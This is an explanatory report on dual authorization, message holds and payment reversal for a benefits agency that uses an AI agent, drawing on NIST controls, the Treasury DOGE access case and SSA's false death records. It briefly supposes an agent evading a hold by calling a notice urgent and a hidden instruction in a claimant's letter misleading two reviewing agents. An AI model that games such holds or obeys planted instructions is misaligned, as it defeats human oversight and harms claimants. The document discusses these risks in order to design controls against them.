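The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards for US federal agencies. Its catalog, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, includes five controls that call for dual authorization. Four are in the table below, and the fifth, MP-6(7), covers wiping storage media. Its companion, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), gives three standard sets of controls, one each for systems whose failure would do low, moderate or high damage.

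| Control | What it covers | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2) | Two people for powerful commands and other actions the agency chooses | No | No | No |
| CM-5(4) | Two people for changes to the system | No | No | No |
| CP-9(7) | Two people for deleting or destroying backups | No | No | No |
| AU-9(5) | Two people for moving or deleting audit records | No | No | No |
| AC-5 | Separation of duties | No | Yes | Yes |

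A system in the high category can therefore meet its standard baseline even if one administrator can delete the backups alone. Agencies are supposed to adjust the baselines to their own risks. NIST says that the baselines do not address insider threats, and advises that an agency facing them probably needs more controls. That must include almost every agency with administrators. An AI agent that works through an employee's account poses much the same risk as an insider, because it already has valid access.

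Adopting AC-3(2) may not change much either, because the agency itself chooses which commands need two people, according to myctrl.tools' copy of the control, *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*. An agency could list one harmless command and report that it has the control. A buyer should ask for the list and then try to run one of the commands with a single account.

### The NSA's two-person rule

In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor working as a system administrator, leaked classified files from the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that about 1,000 administrators had that level of access in parts of its network, according to The Washington Times (2013). On June 23, Alexander announced "a two-man rule" on television, according to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013).

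Under the NSA's two-person rule, an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present. The agency also began locking its server rooms and requiring people to enter in pairs. Schneier, in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, quotes a report that Alexander had about 15,000 sites to fix. A colleague's presence gives less protection than a software rule, because the colleague has to watch the screen and understand each command.

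The NSA was slow to put in place the 40 security measures it had planned after the leak. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general examined seven of them and found four fully or partly in place, according to FCW's *Watchdog* (2017). Government Executive (2017) reported that the NSA had not consistently secured its server racks or finished introducing two-stage logins for its high-level administrators. In 2018 the NSA's own inspector general found that the agency still had not carried out plans for multi-person access to data centers and equipment rooms, according to a Daily Beast article reposted on the Interesting People mailing list.

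Schneier writes in *Protecting Against Leakers* that two-person control can also double personnel costs and that the best defense is to trust fewer people. Alexander was trying to cut the number of administrators by 90 percent. A benefits agency can likewise start by reducing the number of accounts that can run a dangerous command.

### Access to the Treasury's payment systems

The US Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service made nearly 1.3 billion payments worth over $6 trillion in fiscal year 2025. In its Secure Payment System, one employee of the paying agency enters a list of payments and a certifying officer examines and approves it, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026).

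In January 2025 a team from the new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) asked for broad access to the bureau's systems. The bureau meant to give one team member read-only access, but it also gave his account permission to change the Secure Payment System's database. The account could have modified payment amounts, according to GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. If one account can edit the underlying database, a two-person rule in the application gives little protection unless the system rechecks the approved content before paying.

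GAO traced the error to the access request. The requester had switched it between "read-only" and "read/write" several times, and the last entry before approval was "read/write". System managers and security officers must approve such requests, and the bureau followed that procedure. But it had no process for checking that the access it granted matched what the officials had approved. Binding the approval to an exact command would have closed this gap. It would not have helped approvers who overlooked the word "write", so the approval screen should also state what the account will be able to do.

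Official accounts differ on the dates. Gioeli (2025), in *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli*, told a New York court that staff discovered the error on February 6, a day after the team member used the account in a supervised session. GAO and the inspector general date the error to January 31 and its correction to February 1, before the team member first logged in. The earlier dates are probably right, since GAO cites the account's logs. None of the three found that he changed any data.

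A second team member had bureau staff open the systems and show him what he asked for. The logs do not link those sessions to him, so the bureau cannot list everything he saw. A log should also record the person an employee is acting for.

In February 2025 a New York federal court restricted the team's access, citing a "chaotic and haphazard" launch, and in March a Washington judge declined to block that access, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Can Keep Access to Treasury Payment Systems, Court Says* (2025). The New York court partly lifted its restrictions on April 11.

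### What approval costs in staff time

Checking a proposed closure properly might take five minutes. Reviewing 40,000 closures would then take one person about 3,333 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work, and dual authorization would double that.

| What two people approve | Their combined time |
|---|---|
| Each of 40,000 closures | 6,667 hours |
| Each closure on an ordinary day, when there are 500 | 83 hours a day |
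| One daily batch of 500, with each person reading a different 75 cases | 12.5 hours a day |
| 20 rare operations a month, at 30 minutes each | 20 hours a month |

Approving every closure on an ordinary day would take more than ten full-time employees, so the agency has to limit approval to batches or rare operations. A batch approval covers hundreds of cases that nobody has read, so it can catch a widespread error but will probably miss one that affects three people. The agency can use one approver for batches and reserve dual authorization for operations such as lifting the cap, deleting a backup, changing audit records or giving the agent a new tool.

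Software should do the mechanical checks before anyone sees a request. The Treasury Office of Inspector General found that in two months the bureau had made more than 560,000 payments, totaling about $23 billion, with clearly invalid taxpayer numbers, such as 999-99-9999. The office could not determine how many of these payments were improper. A simple program can flag invalid numbers in a volume of payments that no certifying officer could check by hand.

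In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called a human in the loop "untenable". Will reported that Rojas wants agents to do the work "and then report back to us". Rojas would require minimal privileges, risk management, an analysis of the department's networks, and a buffer zone between internal and outside systems. He would also monitor the networks and tools continuously.

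Ajay Phogat, the Customs and Border Protection adviser who favored human involvement, compared the situation to giving a child a gun, where the giver remains responsible. The other officials in Will's account stressed governance without taking a clear side. Staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration, for instance, use only specific models and monitor them continuously.

Rojas's safeguards mainly limit what an agent can reach. A wrongful closure uses a tool and network connection the agent is allowed to use, so network monitoring would probably not detect it. An understaffed agency could follow his approach for routine work and still find 20 hours a month for its most dangerous operations.

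### Can a second AI agent approve?

A second agent could read all 40,000 proposed closures overnight. How many errors it would catch depends on how often both agents make the same mistake.

Suppose all 40,000 closures are wrong and the second agent normally misses 10 percent of errors. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first agent's, it lets 4,000 closures through. Now suppose half of the closures result from something that misleads both agents, such as a false travel record. All 20,000 of those get through, along with 10 percent of the rest, for a total of 22,000.

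Two agents built on the same model are likely to misread a rule in the same way. Using a different supplier's model reduces that risk, but it doesn't help if both agents read the same false record or the same hidden instruction in a claimant's letter. A person who looks only at the first agent's summary is just as easily misled. Any second reviewer, like the commit check in a rollback, needs evidence that the first agent did not use.

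An AI reviewer also doesn't satisfy the federal control, which requires two authorized individuals. The agency can better use it to block suspicious requests or send them to a person, without giving it the power to approve anything. The agency can test the reviewer on the first agent's past errors, since a general accuracy score does not measure how many mistakes the two agents share.

### How two approvals can fail

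An official who clears 200 requests in an hour spends an average of 18 seconds on each and is probably approving them out of habit. The agency can measure this by occasionally inserting a fake request that should be refused and that the software will never run. If approvers accept many of these, the agency should send them fewer requests or make the approval screen clearer. The screen should take its figures from the system of record, not from the agent's summary.

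Two people can also collude. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a state guideline, argues that collusion is much less likely than one person misbehaving alone. That argument is less reassuring when the two are close, like the twin brothers whom prosecutors charged over the 2025 database deletions. AC-3(2) suggests rotating the approvers.

Choosing the second approver at random works only if the requester can't keep trying. If one of nine possible approvers is an accomplice, a single request has an 11 percent chance of reaching them. After ten attempts the chance is 69 percent. The software should therefore send a repeated request back to the person who refused it. Creating an approver's account should also require two people, because otherwise an administrator could add a fake one.

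In an emergency, a second approver may not answer in time. Tenable's *AC 3(2)* contains an older version of AC-3(2) that exempted immediate responses needed for public and environmental safety. NIST now tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring two people in such cases. It also allows agencies to activate emergency accounts without the normal authorization.

The benefits agency could let any supervisor stop the agent alone but require two people to restart it. An emergency account could let one official issue a limited number of hardship payments. Using the account would immediately alert others, and its access would expire after an hour. The account should not be able to delete backups or audit records, because a review the next day could not restore them and deleting them is rarely urgent.

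Two approvers who answer to the same superior may both simply follow that superior's orders. In the SEVIS terminations, a division chief told staff to terminate every record on a list, and if the system had required two approvals, two of his subordinates might well have given them. At the Treasury, senior civil servants reportedly resisted DOGE's requests before officials granted the team access, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *“DOGE” Access to Treasury Payment Systems Raises Serious Risks*. Adding approvers does little if the same leader can replace any of them for refusing.

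The second approver should come from another part of the agency, such as the records office for deletions or the finance office for payments. The log should record approvals, refusals, and the reasons for refusals. An agency head can still overrule both offices, but would have to do so under their own name and in a record that an inspector general or a court can later read.

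## Effects that leave the system and cannot be recalled

Even an operation approved by two people can be wrong, and some of its effects may leave the agency before anyone notices. Software can restore only data it can change. A benefits agency can reopen a case in its own database, but it can't change a bank's records or make an employer forget a medical report.

### The output commit problem

Engineers who design systems to survive crashes encountered this limit decades ago. Their software periodically saves its state and, after a crash, restarts from the last save. Suppose a cash machine hands out $200 and crashes before it saves the new balance. After the restart, the account shows the old balance even though the customer has the money.

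Before a system releases output that it can't take back, it must ensure that it can recover the state that produced it. Researchers call this the output commit problem. The usual solution is to save the state to durable storage before releasing the output, which causes a short delay.

The benefits agency has the same problem with notices. Suppose the agent closes a case at 9:05 and emails the notice at 9:06, and then a disk failure forces staff to restore the database to its 9:00 state. The case is open again, but the claimant has a notice that it is closed. The agency copies its log of changes to locked storage every 15 minutes, so the agent should hold each notice until the copy that includes the case's closure has arrived there.

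This keeps the notice consistent with the database, but both can still be wrong. If the agent relied on another person's travel record, the software will store the wrong decision and then send the wrong notice. The agency also has to wait long enough to have a fair chance of finding the mistake, which takes much longer than 15 minutes.

### What defeats an undo

| What defeats the undo | Example | What compensation remains |
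|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The agency sends a claimant's medical file to her employer | Asking the employer to delete it, warning her, paying for losses |
| Reliance | A bank freezes an account because government data list its owner as dead | Correcting the data, asking the bank to reopen the account, refunding fees |
| A physical event | Officers detain or deport someone because of a wrong status | Release, permission to return, damages |
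| Time | A claimant misses a rent payment, a treatment or an appeal deadline | Back pay, a new appointment, a longer deadline |

After a disclosure, the remedy depends on whether the information can be replaced. A bank can issue a new account number within days, but there is no such remedy for a leaked diagnosis. An outsider's reliance on an error is often easier to repair, because the outsider can usually reverse its action once it learns of the mistake. But it may refuse, as an employer might if it has already filled the job.

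A court can order a detained person's release but can't give back the weeks in detention. Whether a delay can be remedied depends on the case. An agency can often extend an appeal deadline, but a cancer treatment that starts two months late may no longer work. Money transfers have their own recall rules.

### Holding messages before they leave

Zhai and colleagues conclude that a better planner or AI model can't avoid the burden of correcting an effect that has already happened. Their proof follows almost directly from how they define irreversible actions, but their practical advice is sound. They suggest changing the tools, for example by adding a way to compensate for an effect, or moving irreversible steps to the end of the work.

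An outbox, a database table of messages waiting to be sent, makes such a delay possible. When the agent closes a case, the tool saves the new status and the notice in one transaction, so neither is saved without the other. A separate program sends the notice later. Like a payment order, each notice needs an idempotency key in case the program sends it twice.

All outgoing effects of a closure should wait together. If the agency holds the notice but releases the changed payment order, the claimant may lose her money before she learns why.

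The hold should last at least as long as it takes to detect an error. Suppose the agent starts misapplying a rule at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the morning checks miss it. The caps allow 250 closures an hour and 2,000 a day, so the agent wrongly closes 2,000 cases by 5 p.m. on each of three days. Staff stop it at 9 a.m. on Thursday.

| Hold | Notices already sent | Notices that staff can still cancel |
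|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 0 |
| 24 hours | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 48 hours | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 72 hours | 0 | 6,000 |

With a 72-hour hold, the first notices would be due to go out just as staff stopped the agent, so a hold of four working days would be safer. At the usual 500 closures a day, the queue would then contain about 2,000 notices.

Staff also need a cancel command that takes the number of the faulty run, cancels all its waiting messages and reopens the cases. The database should let each message change from "waiting" to either "canceled" or "released", so that a notice can't leave while someone is canceling it. The command should also list the messages already sent, because those need corrections.

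Many agencies learn of mistakes when claimants call about a letter, but claimants can't do that while the letter is on hold in a queue. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the held letters against independent evidence each day.

The hold must not shorten the claimant's notice period either. If the law requires ten days' notice before a benefit ends on April 1, the letter has to go out by Monday, March 22. With a hold of four working days, the agent has to close the case by Tuesday, March 16, or the benefit has to continue for another month.

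The agency can also warn the claimant first, while the decision is still reversible. It could write that it plans to end the benefit on May 1 because of a travel record, ask her to call if this is wrong, and keep paying her in the meantime. A mistaken warning causes worry and a phone call, but no missed rent. Warnings also prompt the early complaints that a hold suppresses. But if all 10,000 monthly closures came a month later, the agency would pay out an extra $15 million a month and might not recover much of it. It could reserve the extra letter for closures that depend on a data match, since a claimant who reports her own new job doesn't need one.

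### Living people in the death records

In 2025, the US Social Security Administration (SSA) deliberately released false data, and the effects reached far beyond its own systems. When staff enter a date of death in the agency's main file of Social Security numbers, software copies the date overnight to the Death Master File. According to the agency's *Requesting SSA's Death Information*, certain federal and state agencies receive the full file. The Commerce Department sells a public version, without state death records, to organizations such as banks and credit companies.

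In April 2025, SSA added 6,231 people who were not known to be dead, according to a letter from the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025). The Department of Homeland Security had told SSA that these people's temporary permission to be in the country had ended.

Jeremiah Schofield, a former senior SSA official, gives the fullest account in a disclosure that Senators Blumenthal and Warren (2026) attached to a letter. His office refused to enter the deaths without evidence, and a lawyer at the agency agreed that it would be illegal. The chief information officer then had his own staff enter them. The staff expected to need at least a few days to check the list but, under pressure, finished by the next morning. They flagged about 40 records in which details such as the name or birth date did not match the number.

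Employees had warned in February that the software let anyone with the right permissions mark a person as dead without proof of death, according to a Washington Post article reprinted in the Daily Herald.

According to Schofield, when a living person has such an entry, banks freeze their accounts and credit cards, their benefits stop, and they can't legally work. There is little public evidence about what happened to each of the 6,231 people, but Kornfield, Rein and Natanson (2025) describe Richard VanMetter, a 76-year-old retired physicist whom SSA had listed by mistake. He learned of the error when his card failed as he tried to buy a $6 sandwich. The government took back his last Social Security payment and cut off his retirement benefits and Medicare. Months later, he was still trying to get his pension payments back.

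To correct the record, a person has to visit a Social Security office with identification. By April 18, nearly three dozen of the immigrants had done so and SSA had reinstated them, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead*.

For an immigrant, that visit could be dangerous. In late April, Homeland Security sent a second list, with 2.7 million names. Schofield alleges that a DOGE member who had moved to Homeland Security expected people on the list to leave the country or be detained after going to a Social Security office for help. SSA staff checked 25 names at random and found that none of the people were dead and most were citizens or permanent residents. As far as Schofield knew, SSA had not marked the people on this list as dead by October 2025. In June 2026, the agency's commissioner told Congress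 that it had not marked any living people as dead since he arrived, according to FedScoop's *SSA hasn't marked living people as dead in database, commissioner says* (2026).

SSA removed the April entries in early June, after about two months. *SSA Reverses Course on April DMF Additions*, an analysis by the data company Berwyn Group, counted nearly 6,000 deletions in one release of the file, compared with about 200 in a normal week. About 407 of the April entries were still in that release. On June 23, SSA began marking the same people's records with a code for having no current immigration status, and a system that banks use to check Social Security numbers listed them as "unverified". Removing the death entries therefore did not restore these people to their position before April.

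SSA staff had planned a hold for another project that spring, which added death dates to more than three million records of people who would have been over about 115. Schofield writes that they wanted to wait two to four weeks after a test run to see whether anyone reported a stopped benefit. The acting commissioner told them to start immediately. Two weeks would probably have been too short, since Social Security pays monthly. By October 2026, the agency had added 17 million death dates in a wider cleanup, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026). If only one in 10,000 were wrong, 1,700 living people would be listed as dead.

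### Correcting copies that others hold

SSA also records living people as dead by mistake. It found that 12,504 of the 5.6 million deaths it recorded in 2025 were wrong, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026). The auditors examined 175 corrections from 2020 to 2024. In 78 of them, staff had not properly documented the reason for the error or the correction, and in two they had not updated the payment records to restart benefits. If the sample is typical, about 280 of the 24,219 people affected in those years had the same payment problem, though two cases are too few for a precise estimate.

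False death records spread automatically, but many of the corrections depend on the person affected. The Social Security Administration's *Language Exhibits for Erroneous Death Cases* (2023) includes a form letter in which the agency (SSA) offers to contact a named organization if the person signs a consent slip. SSA then asks the organization to change its records, but does not ask it to confirm that it has. The consent protects the person's privacy, since SSA has to use her Social Security number, but she may not know which organizations have the false record.

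An agency can take over most of this work if its software records who received each item of data, when, and in which version. Ding and colleagues similarly argue that an agent's outside commitments must stay traceable to the stored information that authorized them. When a caseworker cancels a closure, the software can send a correction to every recorded recipient. Contracts must require recipients that pass the data on, as a credit company might, to pass on corrections too.

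Each recipient should confirm that it has changed its record, because an automatic receipt proves only that the message arrived. If a recipient hasn't confirmed within, say, two working days, the software should give the case to someone who can call. The agency should also check some of the copies. For example, it could ask the school meals office for its current list every month and compare that list with the open cases to find any child still missing from it.

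A new law moves partway toward this. From December 27, 2026, the *Ending Improper Payments to Deceased People Act* (2026) requires SSA to have "clear and convincing evidence" before it records a death in data it may share. SSA must also report errors to certain agencies that receive the data, including those that pay federally funded benefits and the one that runs Do Not Pay, the Treasury service for preventing improper payments. The Act does not require SSA to notify the banks and credit companies that buy the public file, and it does not require recipients to confirm a correction.

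### When waiting does more harm

Some messages are too urgent to hold for four days. If a laboratory finds dangerous bacteria in a town's tap water, people may fall ill while the warning is still in a queue.

An agency can compare the expected harm of sending a wrong message with that of delaying a right one. Suppose a laboratory result that would prompt a warning is wrong 20 percent of the time, and a false warning costs 10,000 households $5 each. The expected harm of sending the warning at once is 0.2 × $50,000, or $10,000. If delaying a true warning by a day causes $100,000 of illness, the expected harm of waiting is 0.8 × $100,000, or $80,000, so the agency should send the warning at once. For a notice that ends a benefit, the comparison usually favors waiting, because sending a correct notice four days later does little harm if the agency has allowed for the notice period.

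Urgent messages still need some protection. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent phones across the state an alert about an incoming missile, and took 38 minutes to send a correction. It had no correction ready, and one employee could send an alert alone. A second person on duty can confirm a warning in less than a minute, and staff can write the correction in advance. An agency should also decide in advance which types of message may skip the hold, so that an agent can't avoid it by calling a notice urgent. Corrections should skip the hold too, if they refer to an earlier message.

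Long holds are harder to justify for death reports, because sharing them with Do Not Pay brought a net benefit of $109 million in the first year, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Ending Improper Payments to Deceased People Act One Pager* (2026), and a long delay would lose some of that. An agency could pause the next payment as soon as a report arrives, but keep the death out of the file that banks buy until someone has confirmed it. A living person wrongly reported dead might then get one payment late, but would still have a working bank account.

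## Payments: when money can be called back and when it cannot

An agency can pause a payment only while the government still has the money. After the money has left, the agency may be able to take it back, ask for it back or claim it as a debt, depending on the payment method. Payment finality is the point after which the sender has no right to take a payment back.

### From the agency to the claimant's bank

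Suppose the benefits agency is a US federal agency that pays its million claimants on the first of each month, in 25 files of 40,000 payments. The agency decides whom to pay, and Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service sends the money.

A certifying officer at the agency must approve each list of payments in the Secure Payment System. According to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Payment Issue Resolution*, large files go through a separate program, and the officer certifies them with a summary schedule. An officer who certifies 40,000 payments may therefore see little more than the totals.

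The bureau withholds money from payees who have overdue debts to the government, then passes the file to a Federal Reserve Bank. The payments travel through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries direct deposits in the United States. They settle when money moves between the banks' accounts, and each claimant's bank then credits the claimant.

| Where the payment is | Who can stop it | How |
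|---|---|---|
| On a draft list | Agency staff | Correct or delete the entry |
| Waiting for certification | The certifying officer | Refuse to certify |
| Certified but not sent | The bureau, if the agency asks in time | Pull the list before release |
| Sent through ACH | Nobody, in practice | Send a reversal after it |
| In the claimant's account | Nobody | Reverse it, request its return or claim a debt |

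The agency controls only the first two stages, so that is where its own holds have to work.

### The rules for each route

The government usually pays by direct deposit. It can also print a check or send money through one of two Federal Reserve services, Fedwire for large same-day transfers or FedNow for instant payments.

| Route | Can the agency take the money back? | Time limit | What the receiving bank can do |
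|---|---|---|---|
| ACH | Yes, for certain errors | Five banking days after settlement | Reject the reversal if the account is closed or has too little money |
| ACH benefit paid after a death | Yes, from the bank | 120 days after the agency learns of the death | Limit what it owes if it did not know of the death |
| Fedwire | No | None | Agree to send the money back |
| FedNow | No | 60 days to request a return, longer for fraud | Return all, part or none of it |
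| Treasury check | Yes, until someone cashes it | The check expires after one year | Verify the check with Treasury before cashing it |

For a check, the agency asks Treasury to stop payment and cancel it, then pays the person another way. If a thief has already cashed the check with a forged signature, Treasury can reclaim the money from the bank that accepted it. If the right person has cashed a check that the agency should never have sent, the agency has to claim the money back as a debt.

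### What an ACH reversal can correct

A reversal is a new entry that withdraws the amount of an earlier payment from the recipient's account. *Reversals and Enforcement*, from Nacha, the association that writes the ACH rules, lists the permitted reasons: a duplicate, a wrong recipient, a wrong amount, certain payroll payments to departing employees, and some wrong dates. A deposit made on the wrong date can be reversed for that reason only if the date was later than the sender intended, so an agency can't reverse a benefit because it paid a week early.

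The list also leaves out the mistake a benefits agent is most likely to make, paying someone who does not qualify. That payment reaches the person the agency chose, in the amount it chose. The federal regulation *Federal Government Participation in the Automated Clearing House* (eCFR) lets an agency reverse any "duplicate or erroneous entry". It doesn't define "erroneous" and uses Nacha's definitions for terms it leaves undefined, so the word arguably has the same narrow meaning in the regulation. The agency must also certify that the reversal complies with the law on recovering the underlying payment.

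The reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days after the original payment settled. Stockman Bank's *Reversals*, a page for business customers, warns that even a timely reversal may fail, because the receiving bank need not post one that would overdraw the account. The University of Georgia's payroll office (UGA) tells departments that a pullback works only if the employee still has the money. The office may not reissue the pay until it has confirmed that the pullback succeeded. If a reversal fails for lack of funds, the sender may try again within the same five days, according to The Clearing House's *PaymentsPulse April 29th Edition* (2021).

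Anyone who reverses a single payment must make a reasonable attempt to tell the recipient by the day the reversal settles. An agency doesn't have to reach the person before it takes the money. According to the Federal Register (2017), the bureau proposed exempting federal agencies because its attempts to reach people often failed, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. When a sender reverses a whole file, it doesn't have to notify recipients at all, according to a training slide by Macha, a payments association. An agency that reverses 40,000 payments should message everyone anyway, because many of them will otherwise think their money was stolen.

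### Asking, taking and claiming

A vendor may offer "payment recall" without explaining which of three quite different powers it means.

After the five days have passed, an agency can send the recipient's bank a return request, but the bank can refuse to send the money back. Since April 2025, Nacha's rules have required banks to answer these requests within ten banking days. However, the federal regulation still adopts the 2021 edition of those rules, so a bank may not have to meet that deadline when the request comes from a federal agency.

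A right to debit lets the agency take a payment back without getting the recipient's consent at the time. People who sign up for federal direct deposit agree in advance that the government may reverse duplicate or erroneous payments.

An agency can claim a debt without the bank's agreement or money in the account, but this takes much longer. The agency has to notify the person of the debt and give them a chance to see the records, dispute the claim and agree on a repayment plan. Benefit programs often add a right of appeal, and some let the agency waive the debt if the person was not at fault and can't afford to repay it. After that, the government can withhold money from the person's other federal payments. The $400 overpayment in the earlier example would normally be a debt of this kind, because the agency discovered it weeks after paying.

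### A duplicate file of $60 million

Suppose the agency's software sends one of its 25 files twice, and both copies settle on Tuesday, June 1, 2027. Each of 40,000 claimants receives $3,000 instead of $1,500, so the agency overpays by $60 million.

If staff find the error two days later, on June 3, they can reverse the whole file. According to Macha's slide, they must do this within 24 hours of discovering the error and within five banking days of settlement. The agency therefore has until June 4 to send the reversing file, which must reach the banks by June 8.

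If 90 percent of the claimants still have the extra money, the first attempt recovers 36,000 payments, or $54 million. Staff retry the other 4,000 before June 8 and recover 1,000 of them.

If staff find the error after ten days, on June 11, the right to debit has ended and they can only ask the banks for help. Assume the banks return 8,000 payments, mostly from customers who agree to the return.

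| | Found June 3 | Found June 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered by reversal | 37,000 payments, $55.5 million | None |
| Returned at the agency's request | None needed so far | 8,000 payments, $12 million |
| Left as debts | 3,000 people, $4.5 million | 32,000 people, $48 million |
| Staff time at 30 minutes per debt | 1,500 hours | 16,000 hours |

The recovery rates are guesses and would probably be lower for people who live from one payment to the next. But the deadline is fixed, and an agency that reconciles its payments only once a month will usually miss it.

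The reversal can cause a second error if the software sends the reversing file twice, because it may then take the claimants' proper June payment as well. Each reversal therefore needs an idempotency key, as a payment order does, and a link to the payment it cancels.

### Benefits paid after a death

When a claimant dies, the agency may keep paying for months before it finds out. It can then recover the payments from the bank that received them, through a process called reclamation. If the bank doesn't return what it owes, the government can take the money from the account the bank uses at the Federal Reserve. State law and the bank's contract with its customer determine whether the bank can recover that money from the customer.

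A bank that knew of the death owes everything it received afterwards, but one that didn't know can limit its liability by certifying this and naming the people who withdrew the money.

Suppose a claimant dies on February 10, 2027, and the agency learns of it on August 20, after sending six more payments of $1,500, a total of $9,000. The account holds $2,000 when the bank receives the notice, so the bank returns $2,000. The agency then tries to collect the other $7,000 from whoever withdrew it. If it collects nothing, the bank also owes any payment that arrived within 45 days of the death. Only the March 1 payment did, so the government recovers $3,500 and loses $5,500.

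The agency must start a reclamation within 120 days of when it learned of the death, or would have learned of it with reasonable practices. It generally can't reclaim payments more than six years old, unless the account holds more than the total paid in the past six years.

This power depends on the death record being right. The retired physicist whom the Social Security Administration listed as dead lost his last payment, probably through a reclamation. If a bank discovers its customer is alive, it must inform the agency. The agency must then return the money to the bank if it decides the reclamation was improper.

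### When payment is final within seconds

With Fedwire, the Federal Reserve pays the receiving bank when it credits the bank's account or sends it the payment order, whichever comes first. The official commentary on eCFR describes the credit as "final and irrevocable when made". FedNow has the same rule, but it also runs at night and on weekends, and the recipient's bank has to make the money available almost immediately. If an agent sends a wrong FedNow payment overnight or on a weekend, the recipient can spend the money before agency staff are back at work to notice the mistake.

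Finality does not make the recipient the rightful owner of a mistaken payment. The sender can't pull the money back through the payment system but may still be able to sue, because the commentary preserves claims under the law of mistake and restitution.

The recipient's bank can stop a FedNow payment only before accepting it. Under the FedNow rules on eCFR, the bank can take extra time before accepting if it has reasonable cause to believe that the recipient isn't entitled to the money, for example because it suspects fraud. But it has no way to recognize a payment that the agency's own agent miscalculated.

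After sending a payment, the sender can request a return. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) recommend that the receiving bank respond by the end of the next business day and finish any investigation within ten business days. An agency should therefore let its agent use FedNow and Fedwire only for urgent payments, such as disaster aid, and set low limits on those.

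### Checks before release

The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Issuing Payments* makes agencies responsible for validating payee information against other sources, including Do Not Pay, a service that compares payees with records such as lists of deaths. According to the bureau's *DNP Digest* (2021), a match did not stop a payment by itself at that time. The agency had to research the match and decide whether to pay, and the bureau was only considering an automatic stop. Because some death records are false, a match should only put the payment on hold until a person has checked the case.

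The agency should also confirm that the bank account belongs to the claimant. A bank may process a payment by its account number even if the payment names someone other than the account holder, as long as the bank doesn't know about the mismatch. One wrong digit can therefore send a claimant's benefit to a stranger. If the bank later notices, it has to tell the agency promptly, but the stranger may already have spent the money.

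To catch the duplicate in the example, the agency has to add up everything it has sent for June. The total is $1.56 billion instead of $1.5 billion, and 40,000 people appear twice. Comparing each file with last month's would miss the duplicate, because the second copy has the usual 40,000 payments and $60 million total. A hold should apply to any file that repeats a claimant and month, or that changes an unusual number of bank accounts.

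An agency should be able to finish these checks well before the first of the month. The federal regulation exempts agencies from Nacha's rule that a deposit must take effect within two banking days of processing, so an agency can send its file early. It is even better for the agency to keep the file in its own outbox until the last safe day, because its staff can then stop it without anyone else's help.

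### The officer who has to repay

Under federal law, an officer who certifies an illegal or incorrect payment may have to repay it personally. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, can relieve an officer who did not know of the problem and could not have discovered it with reasonable diligence. An officer who is unsure whether a payment is legal can ask GAO for a decision beforehand. The U.S. Department of State's *Voucher Certification and Payment* (2012) applies the certification requirement to all of the department's payment lists.

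An AI agent can prepare the figures for a payment, but it can't serve as the certifying officer who is accountable for them. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service requires certifying officers to be government employees, pass an exam and renew their designation each year. It also bars anyone from both entering and certifying payments.

That protection is weaker than it seems if the officer sees only a total. No employee could repay $60 million, and it is unclear what reasonable diligence means for 40,000 decisions made by software. The officer should at least get the comparison with earlier files, a random sample of cases with independent evidence, and a list of the agent's unusual payments. Without these, the officer has a good reason to refuse.

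### From paper to electronic payments

In March 2025, President Trump ordered Treasury to stop issuing paper checks by September 30, as far as the law allows. The order has exceptions, including for people without access to banking and for some emergencies. It gives fraud as one reason, since checks are far more likely than electronic payments to be lost, stolen or altered.

An agency can cancel a check while it is in the mail. Direct deposit removes those days but gives the agency five banking days to reverse certain errors, which it couldn't do after a payee cashed a check. The change is often worthwhile for duplicate payments, but when the payee doesn't qualify, the agency loses its only easy way to stop the money after release.

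The order's overall effect is modest because 96.5 percent of the bureau's payments were already electronic in fiscal year 2019. It would matter more if agencies used it as a reason to adopt instant payments, which settle immediately and cannot be reversed.

### Reversal as a power over the recipient

A tool that can reverse 40,000 duplicate payments can also take $1,500 each from 40,000 people who are entitled to the money. They might get no warning and find out when their rent payment fails.

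Nacha's rules give recipients some protection against improper reversals. A consumer can sign a statement and have the bank return the reversal within about 60 days. A business or a city has much less time, because its bank must return the reversal by the opening of business on the second banking day after it settles. Nacha can also fine serious abuse up to $500,000, but federal agencies are exempt because the federal regulation excludes Nacha's enforcement rules.

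The federal government used this power on New York City in February 2025. On February 4, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid the city about $80 million in grants for sheltering migrants. On February 11, the government withdrew the same amount from the city's bank account without notice, and the city discovered it the next day. A week after the withdrawal, FEMA sent a letter saying it was withholding the money because of concerns about criminal activity at a hotel used as a shelter.

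If the payment settled on the day FEMA made it, February 11 was the fifth banking day afterwards, the last day on which a reversal was possible. But FEMA's stated concern was how the city used the money, not a duplicate payment or an error in the recipient, amount or date. Federal grant rules let an agency withhold money from a recipient that breaks the conditions, but they require the agency to give the recipient an opportunity to object. FEMA withdrew the money before giving the city that opportunity. The city's bank would have had only until the morning of February 13 to return the entry as improper.

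The city sued on February 21. In March a federal judge declined to order the immediate return of the money because the city had not shown irreparable harm. The ruling did not decide whether the withdrawal was lawful, but it left the government holding the money during the lawsuit, a large practical advantage for whoever can reverse a payment.

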